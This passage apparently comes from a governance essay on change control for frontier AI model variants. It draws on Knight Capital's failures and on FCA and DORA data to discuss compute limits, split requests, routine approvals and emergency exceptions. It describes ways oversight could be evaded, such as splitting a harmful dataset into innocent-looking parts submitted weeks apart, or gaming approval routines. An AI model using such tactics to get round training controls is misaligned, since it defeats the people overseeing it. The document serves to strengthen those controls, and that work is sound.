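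Knight had learned too little from an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticized it for not asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. By the same reasoning, when a variant fails, a frontier company should check whether other teams use the same data, script or grader.

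### Split requests

Any limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose an engineer wants to train A-3 with 3 percent of the original compute, three times what the envelope allows. She could not get around the limit by submitting three runs of 1 percent, each starting from the previous result, because the limit applies to the running total along the variant's lineage. Asking two colleagues to submit some of the runs would fail for the same reason. Merging three separate fine-tunes would not work either, because the envelope excludes merges.

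Data are harder to count, because someone could divide a harmful dataset into parts that each look innocent and submit them weeks apart. When reviewers add a dataset to the approved list, they should therefore check what else the same team has submitted, and an audit should cover the whole chain of runs behind a variant, not just the latest. Tests on the finished checkpoint also give some protection, because they apply to the combined effect of the parts.

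The company should not discourage small runs. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, and an engineer who tests after each small step can see where a problem began. She can split the work freely, as long as the limits apply to the total.

### Routine approvals

Reviewers who approve the same kind of request every day may stop reading the requests. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) counts approval without proper consideration as a way of evading the process, alongside openly bypassing it without consequences. Careless approval is harder to detect than open bypassing because it leaves the same records as a careful review.

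The main remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that when every change goes through the same process, people cannot give enough attention to the ones that need it. If reviewers have approved 200 similar requests unchanged, and audits have found nothing wrong, the company could consider an envelope for that type of request. It should keep the audits, because 200 requests without a fault are consistent with a fault rate of up to about 1.5 percent. For requests that still need individual approval, the company can test its reviewers with planted flaws, as it would for proposals from AI agents.

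This pressure on reviewers will probably grow. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI tools help teams deliver more software but often reduce stability. If the same happens with model variants, reviewers will face more requests, and more of those requests will have problems.

### Emergency exceptions

An exception for emergencies can become the normal route for anyone in a hurry. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3 to 5 percent of the total, but almost 20 percent at some firms. Of these emergency changes, 1.5 percent caused new incidents, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This might mean that people take more care in an emergency. The FCA also suggests that firms may not have recorded a new incident when the change was a response to an existing one.

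A frontier company could approve the most likely emergency actions in advance, such as restoring the last approved configuration, switching on a stricter classifier or withdrawing a tool. Staff would rehearse each action so that they would not discover during an emergency, as Knight's technicians did, that the old version no longer worked. New weights would still need two signatures and the basic safety tests described earlier.

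The company should also count its emergency exceptions. With 400 runs a week, a rate of 20 percent would mean 80 emergencies, an implausible number. If most of them came from one team, the most likely cause would be slow handling of its ordinary requests. DORA advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency, and a team that gets an answer within an hour has little reason to ask for an exception.
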